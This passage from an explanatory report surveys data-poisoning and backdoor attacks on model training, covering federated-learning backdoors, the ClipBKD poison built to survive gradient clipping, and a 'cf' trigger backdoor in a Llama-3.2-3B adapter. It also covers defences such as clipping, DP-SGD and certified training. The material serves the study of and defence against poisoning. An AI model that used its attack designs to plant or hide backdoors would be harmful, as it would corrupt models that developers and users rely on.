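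More local updates have a similar effect to a higher learning rate. A participant with 500 images, a batch size of 64 and two passes through the data makes 14 updates, counting only full batches. Halving the batch size to 32 raises this to 30, while making 20 passes at the original batch size raises it to 140. Lachnit and Karame also expect small batches and high learning rates to help the model learn general patterns instead of memorising individual examples, which would make it less vulnerable to a backdoor.

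Once the attackers leave, honest training gradually erases the backdoor. If a parameter responds only to the trigger, as in the earlier trigger model, weight decay alone shrinks it. Without momentum, the fraction it loses per round is approximately

learning rate × weight decay × number of local updates

With a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and 14 updates per round, weight decay alone shrinks a backdoor parameter by 0.07% per round, so the parameter takes about 990 rounds to halve. Doubling both the learning rate and the weight decay and making 30 updates per round raises the shrinkage to 0.6%, which halves the parameter in about 115 rounds. In a real network, clean gradients can erase the backdoor faster.

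### How much the settings helped

Lachnit and Karame tested four published attacks, mainly on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Each round used 10 of 100 participants, and 10% of all participants were malicious. The attackers joined after 1,000 rounds of clean training and stayed for 200. Training then continued for another 4,000 rounds.

The researchers measured the attack success rate (backdoor accuracy) and its 50% lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack until the rate drops below 50% for good. The table shows how many percentage points each change by honest participants took off the average success rate during the attack. It compares the attackers' best results across the settings they tried.

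| Change by honest participants | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Local passes from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Unclear, because some runs diverged |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

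A3FL, which keeps adjusting its trigger to the changing model, was the hardest to suppress while the attackers were present. But its backdoor faded much sooner after they left. The higher learning rate cut its lifespan by 87%, and the stronger weight decay cut it by 96%.

With no other defence on the server, combining well-chosen settings cut the lifespan of the A3FL backdoor by 98.6% and its success rate by up to 20.9 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 points.

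Raising momentum to 0.99 lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 24.8 points, but momentum had no significant effect on the backdoors in a statistical analysis of all the runs. In the same analysis, the five settings together explained less than a fifth of the variation in attack success. The analysis assumed linear effects, so it may understate the settings' influence, but other factors clearly mattered too.

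These results also cast doubt on the reported strength of published attacks. The original A3FL experiments cut the honest participants' learning rate to 0.002 just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it at 0.02, average backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42% and the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79%, though ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. They surveyed 15 attack papers and found little apparent justification for the honest participants' settings.

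A developer who trains one model on a single pool of data cannot use the learning rate in this way, because the same rate applies to clean and poisoned examples. Raising the rate can help the attacker, as it did in Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo experiments.

### Small changes to the input

An attacker who cannot alter the training data may still fool a trained model by slightly changing its input. In 2023 tests by Ma and colleagues, image models trained with SGD withstood such changes better than those trained with Adam or RMSProp.

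Developers can also prepare a model for such attacks through adversarial training, which alters the training images to raise the loss and then trains the model on them. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares SGD, AdamW and Muon under this method. In one test, the attacker altered images using changes computed on a different model. At the end of training, the network's accuracy on these images was about 85% with Muon, 81% with SGD and 71% with AdamW.

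Adversarial training also weakens some poisons. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a moderately strong version of it, accuracy recovered to between 80% and 83% under all six poisons they tested. However, the method lowered accuracy on clean data from about 94% to 81%.

### Recovering the training data

Muon did less well in a privacy test. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) tried to reconstruct training images from a trained classifier's weights. Their attacker knew the network's design and the type of optimiser but had none of the training data.

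The earlier classifier trained on (2, 1) and its opposite, (−2, −1), shows why the optimiser matters. Gradient descent gave weights in the direction (2, 1), which reveals the training point except for its scale. Adam gave weights in the direction (1, 1). It would have given the same direction for (3, 1) or (1, 5), so an attacker learns only that both coordinates have the same sign.

In a larger network, the final weights depend on a weighted sum of gradients from the examples closest to the decision boundary. The attacker starts with made-up images and adjusts them until their gradients fit the weights. How closely they have to fit depends on the optimiser. For a model with a single 100 × 100 weight matrix, the theory gives these counts:

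| Optimiser | What the gradients have to match | Independent continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | The direction of the whole weight vector | 9,999 |
| Muon | The input and output directions of the matrix's strongest pattern | 198 |
| Adam, with ε close to zero | The positions and signs of the largest weights | 0 |

Muon revealed the most in the main experiments, although by this count SGD should have. Habani and colleagues explain that the theory describes the direction the weights approach after very long training, and that Muon gets close to it sooner. They trained classifiers on 500 images, either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 pictures sorted into two classes. The reconstructions from Muon models most resembled training images, those from SGD models showed coarser structure, and those from Adam models were mostly unrecognisable.

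SGD leaked about as much as Muon when the training set was small, and as much or more with some network designs. Adam resisted best throughout, but Habani and colleagues tested only certain attacks and offer no formal guarantee of privacy. Adam's protection may also weaken with very long training, because Fan and Szepesvári proved that, for linear classifiers, Adam with a positive ε eventually approaches the same solution as gradient descent.

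## Defences that change the update

A developer who cannot tell which training examples are poisoned can still limit how far any one example moves the model. Krum and worker momentum do something similar for gradients reported by separate workers. The defences below mostly act on the gradients of individual examples, so they also work when one developer trains on a single pool of data.

### Clipping each example's gradient

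Per-example clipping shrinks every gradient g that is longer than a limit C, before the optimiser averages the batch:

g → g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of g. In the earlier model that learns one number from 99 examples at 0 and one at 100, training without clipping ends at θ = 1. With a limit of 1, the poisoned example's slope shrinks to −1, and training settles where

99θ − 1 = 0

which gives θ ≈ 0.01. Raising the poisoned value from 100 to a million makes no difference, because the clipped slope is still −1. An attacker can only gain more influence by adding more examples.

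| Poisoned examples out of 100, each with the value 100 | θ without clipping | θ with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 60 | 99.3 |

Once the poisoned examples outnumber the genuine ones, clipping helps the attacker, because the genuine slopes are then the ones that clipping shrinks.

*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reports a similar turning point for a method that estimates gradients without backpropagation. The researchers mislabelled between 0% and 90% of the training data at random. Clipping improved test accuracy until about half the labels were wrong. Mislabelled examples had larger estimated gradients, so training clipped them much more often. An attacker, however, would choose examples more carefully than this random mislabelling did.

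Clipping also suppresses unusual but genuine examples. If the value of 100 were a correct measurement, the right answer would be 1, and clipped training would miss it by a factor of 100. In the label experiments, clipping consistently raised the training loss, and it also reduced the weight of examples whose correct label was ambiguous.

### Clipping the average instead

Developers of large models commonly use clipping too, but they usually clip the averaged gradient of the whole batch, which does not limit one example's share of that average. In the one-number model, the full-batch slope at θ = 0 is −1, so a limit of 1 does not change it and training still ends at θ = 1. With a poisoned value of 10,000, the average slope at θ = 0 is −100. Clipping makes the early steps smaller, but training still ends at θ = 100.

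Smaller batches give some protection. Suppose training splits the 100 examples into ten batches of ten. The batch with the poisoned example has an average slope of about −10, which clipping cuts to −1, while each of the other nine has a slope of θ. At a low learning rate, training settles near θ = 0.11, where 9θ = 1.

This matters for gradient accumulation, which processes a large batch in pieces and adds up their gradients. Developers usually clip only after the last piece. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, found that clipping each piece separately can improve training with almost no extra computation. By the arithmetic above, it would also reduce the influence of a single poisoned example, though their theory concerns extreme gradient noise rather than poison.

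Clipping each example's gradient separately takes longer, because ordinary backpropagation returns only the sum over the batch. Nobile and Grohs found that per-example clipping trained an image network better than SGD with momentum or standard clipping, even after accounting for the extra time.

Per-example clipping is less effective against a backdoor, because clean examples do not counteract the poison. In the earlier trigger model, about 230 poisoned examples bring the trigger's weight u to 0.9. If clipping limits the slope for u to 0.1, each example moves u by at most 0.001, and the attacker needs 900 examples, about four times as many. The number still does not grow with the amount of clean data.

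### Adding noise

At every update, differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C. Researchers developed it to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training data. It does this by limiting how much any single record can change the model, which also limits the effect of a single poisoned record.

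The formal guarantee compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. Let A be the training procedure and S any set of possible models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of data sets and every S. Here ε is the privacy budget (not the small constant in Adam), and δ is a small extra allowance. A lower ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise.

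For poisoning, S can be the set of models that give the attacker's chosen answer. Suppose training on clean data produces such a model 1% of the time, ε is 1 and δ is negligible. One poisoned example can raise this to at most 2.7%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives the general rule that with k changed examples, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and the allowance for δ grows too. In the same case, the limit is 7.4% for two poisoned examples, 20% for three and 55% for four. For five it exceeds 100%, so it is no longer a constraint. To limit 250 poisoned documents as tightly as ε = 1 limits a single one, a developer would need an ε of 0.004.

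### Gradient shaping

DP-SGD may still help when its guarantee is too weak to be useful. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples. The poisoned gradients were usually larger and pointed in a different direction, but for a backdoor, both differences shrank as the model learned the trigger. Hong and colleagues proposed gradient shaping, which covers any defence that reduces these differences during training. They tested this with DP-SGD, often using too little noise for meaningful privacy.

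Their main targeted attack used a single clean-label example, added while the developer retrained an existing model. The attacker knew the model's weights and could try up to 100 different poisons for each target. The table shows how many targets the attacker could get mislabelled and what share of its accuracy the model lost.

| Data and model | Defence | Attack success rate | Share of accuracy lost |
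|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, linear classifier | None | 46.6% | |
| Shopping records, linear classifier | Clipping | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| Shopping records, linear classifier | Clipping and noise | 9.0% | Under 10% |
| Clothing images, small network | Clipping | 1.3% | 4% |
| Clothing images, small network | Clipping and noise | 0% | Under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | None | 50.0% | |
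| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Clipping | 21.0% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Clipping and noise | 21.2% | 15% |

On CIFAR-10, two settings gave about the same protection at very different costs, so a developer would have to tune the defence carefully.

Clipping alone did little against several poisoned examples at once. On the shopping records, the attack still succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping limit tested. The tightest limit raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from about 1.1 to 5.4 and reduced the model's accuracy by about 1%. Adding strong noise cut the success rate to 7.1% but reduced the model's accuracy by 75%. Hong and colleagues explain that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while genuine gradients shrink as the model learns.

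DP-SGD helped even when it covered only part of training. In the single-example attack on shopping records, using a private optimiser only for retraining cut the success rate from 46.6% to 17.8%. Using one only for the original training, before any poison was added, cut the rate to 16.7%.

Clipping had mixed results against availability attacks. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 10,800 clothing images plus 4,320 poisoned ones. When the poison consisted of randomly mislabelled images, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. A stronger published attack caused a loss of 17.8%, which clipping did not reduce, and at one clipping limit the loss rose to 21.7%. This attack used thousands of copies of just three images, so their clipped gradients added up. The researchers consider this poison unrealistic, and removing duplicates would eliminate nearly all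 of it.

Other ways of making a model less sensitive to poison also reduce accuracy. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) adds a term to the loss that penalises the model for reacting strongly to small changes in the input. In deep image networks, a larger penalty made backdoors less effective but always lowered test accuracy. Training for 450 epochs instead of 90 brought training accuracy back up but also strengthened the backdoor.

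### Poison designed to survive clipping

The attacks that Hong and colleagues tested were not designed to get past clipping. Jagielski and colleagues built one that was, called ClipBKD. In a linear classifier, an example's gradient lies along its input x. Most poisons try to make the gradient long, which clipping undoes. ClipBKD instead chooses the direction of x, in four steps:

1. Find the direction in which the clean inputs vary least.
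2. Create an input in that direction, about as long as an ordinary one.
3. Give it the label that the model considers least likely.
4. Put one or more copies into the training data.

Suppose the clipped gradients of clean examples typically measure 0.9 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A poisoned gradient of length 1 is about the usual size if it points in the first direction, but 100 times the usual size if it points in the second. Flynn and colleagues found that triggers work best in low-variance directions for much the same reason.

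Jagielski and colleagues used ClipBKD to measure how much privacy DP-SGD provides in practice. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data, then checked how reliably a test could tell the two groups apart. They used the result to calculate a lower bound on the true ε. A higher bound means that each poisoned example had a more detectable effect on the model.

On two classes of clothing images, with clipping but no noise, an ordinary backdoor gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11. When every run started from the same weights, ClipBKD needed only one poisoned example among 6,000 to reach 4.54, the highest bound that 500 runs can establish. With random starting weights, the bound was between 0.10 and 0.79, depending on the clipping limit. With enough noise to guarantee an ε of 1, it never exceeded 0.17.

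Clipping without noise gives no formal guarantee, and stopping older attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones. The ClipBKD attack is a weaker threat than its test results may suggest, because the test detected a shift in the model's output on the poisoned input, which can be much smaller than the change needed to make a model misbehave.

*BadGD* (Wang and Cheng, 2024) argues that attackers can exploit noisy gradient descent itself. The attacker adds an example whose input points along the model's current weight vector, and enlarges it until the change in the gradient stands out from the noise. Each update then uses more of the privacy budget, so a developer who wants to keep ε fixed has to add more noise and lose accuracy. However, the paper analyses only the squared loss, and its version of noisy gradient descent has no clipping. In DP-SGD, clipping limits the change in the gradient,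 so enlarging the example further would not help.

### DP-SGD on a language model

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) ran the test closest to a modern language model. They trained an adapter for Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to classify the sentiment of 67,349 short texts. The attacker inserted a trigger, the meaningless word "cf", into some of the texts and gave them a chosen label. The table shows how often the trigger produced that label afterwards.

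| Poisoned examples | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The defence nearly eliminated a backdoor that needed only 67 examples, but had almost no effect against 3,367 examples. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 95.8% to about 94% at ε = 8, and to between 88% and 90% at ε = 1. The looser setting, ε = 8, gave nearly the same protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

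The protection against 67 examples was measured in experiments and far exceeds the formal guarantee. At ε = 1, the guarantee allows 67 examples to multiply the attack's probability by e⁶⁷, which is no practical limit. An attacker who designed the poison with DP-SGD in mind might need fewer examples than this standard attack. Waheed and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones.

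ONION, a simpler defence that uses a language model to detect and delete out-of-place words, did better against larger numbers of poisoned examples. It kept the attack success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% however many examples were poisoned, but reduced accuracy by about two points. ONION works by finding the trigger. A trigger made of ordinary words would be harder to find, whereas DP-SGD does not depend on what the trigger looks like.

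These tests involved fine-tuning for a single classification task, so they do not show whether DP-SGD would stop 250 poisoned documents during pretraining, or how much it would reduce the quality of the text a model generates.

### An interval for every parameter

Certified training calculates a limit on what an attacker could achieve in a particular training run. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep an interval for each parameter instead of a single value. At every update, they widen the interval to cover every value that an attacker controlling a given number of examples could cause. The final intervals contain every model this attacker could produce. If all those models give the same answer to some input, no attack of that size can change the answer.

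Sosnin and colleagues' method works with ordinary SGD if the attacker can change each example only slightly. If the attacker can insert any example, the developer has to clip gradients, because otherwise one example could move the parameters any distance. Sosnin and colleagues clip each component of the gradient to between −κ and κ, which suits intervals better than limiting the gradient's overall length.

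The update for each interval is

lowest new θ = lowest old θ − η × highest possible average slope

highest new θ = highest old θ − η × lowest possible average slope

For example, suppose the one-number model has 100 examples, all at 0, and the attacker can replace any one of them. Training starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.1 and κ = 1. The 99 remaining examples have a slope of 0, and the replacement can have any slope from −1 to 1. The average slope is therefore between −0.01 and 0.01, so the new interval for θ runs from −0.001 to 0.001.

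At the second update, the slope of each genuine example also lies somewhere between −0.001 and 0.001, because it equals θ. The lowest possible average slope is then

(99 × (−0.001) − 1)/100 = −0.01099

and the top of the interval rises to 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01099, or about 0.0021. No attacker can reach this value. The calculation combines the highest θ with genuine slopes that occur only at the lowest θ. If θ really is 0.001, the genuine slopes are positive and pull it back, so the highest value an attacker can reach is about 0.0019. The error compounds from one update to the next.

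| Updates | Calculated interval | What an attacker can actually reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.0010 | ±0.0010 |
| 2 | ±0.0021 | ±0.0019 |
| 10 | ±0.016 | ±0.0065 |
| 40 | ±0.43 | ±0.0099 |

The guarantee stays correct, but the interval soon becomes too wide to be useful. Networks with many parameters add another source of error, because the calculation assumes the worst poisoned examples for each parameter separately, although no single set could be the worst for all of them. The interval also widens faster in larger networks and at higher learning rates. Larger batches help because they dilute a fixed number of poisoned examples, so Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer epochs than usual.

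### What the certificates covered

The method typically increased training time by less than a factor of two. Sosnin and colleagues applied it to models that predict household electricity use, classify handwritten digits and retinal scans, and predict steering angles for a self-driving car.

The retinal-scan experiment fine-tuned the last layers of a network that already distinguished healthy from diseased eyes. The fine-tuning introduced a disease missing from the original data, and the images of this disease might be poisoned. Each batch held 6,000 images, half of them showing the new disease. Certified accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any attack of the given size could cause.

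If the attacker could change only labels, certified accuracy fell to the original network's accuracy at about 600 poisoned images per batch, a fifth of the new disease's images. Beyond that point, the certificate no longer guaranteed that fine-tuning had improved the model. The guarantees were weaker if the attacker could also alter pixels arbitrarily. The certificate was very weak against a backdoor attacker, who could change the test images as well. Even with no poisoned training data, pixel changes of 0.009 at test time pushed certified accuracy below 50%.

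On handwritten digits with false labels, the method gave better certificates than randomised smoothing, an earlier technique for linear models, but only for small numbers of false labels. It never beat Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, so that each false example can change only one vote. That comparison used 3,000 models, which need 3,000 times the storage of one.

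Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, later adapted the method to privacy and to the deletion of training data. They also tightened the intervals by replacing some of the interval arithmetic with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that can track how quantities depend on each other. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to remove the overestimate altogether. In the one-number example, an exact calculation would give ±0.0099 after 40 updates instead of ±0.43. For neural networks, however, no known method can efficiently find the exact range of a gradient in every case, even for one update.

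The certificates also take the starting weights and data order as given, so they do not cover an attacker who tampers with the random numbers that determine them, unless the developer verifies those separately.

The 2024 experiments did not include a language model, and pretraining would make the calculation much harder. To cover 250 poisoned documents that could be anywhere in the data, the method has to allow, at every update, for all 250 landing in that batch. If each document fills one sequence, that is about a quarter of a batch of 1,024 sequences, the size that Souly and colleagues used for Pythia. Pythia's training took 143,000 updates, and the interval in the one-number example was already more than 40 times too wide after 40 updates.
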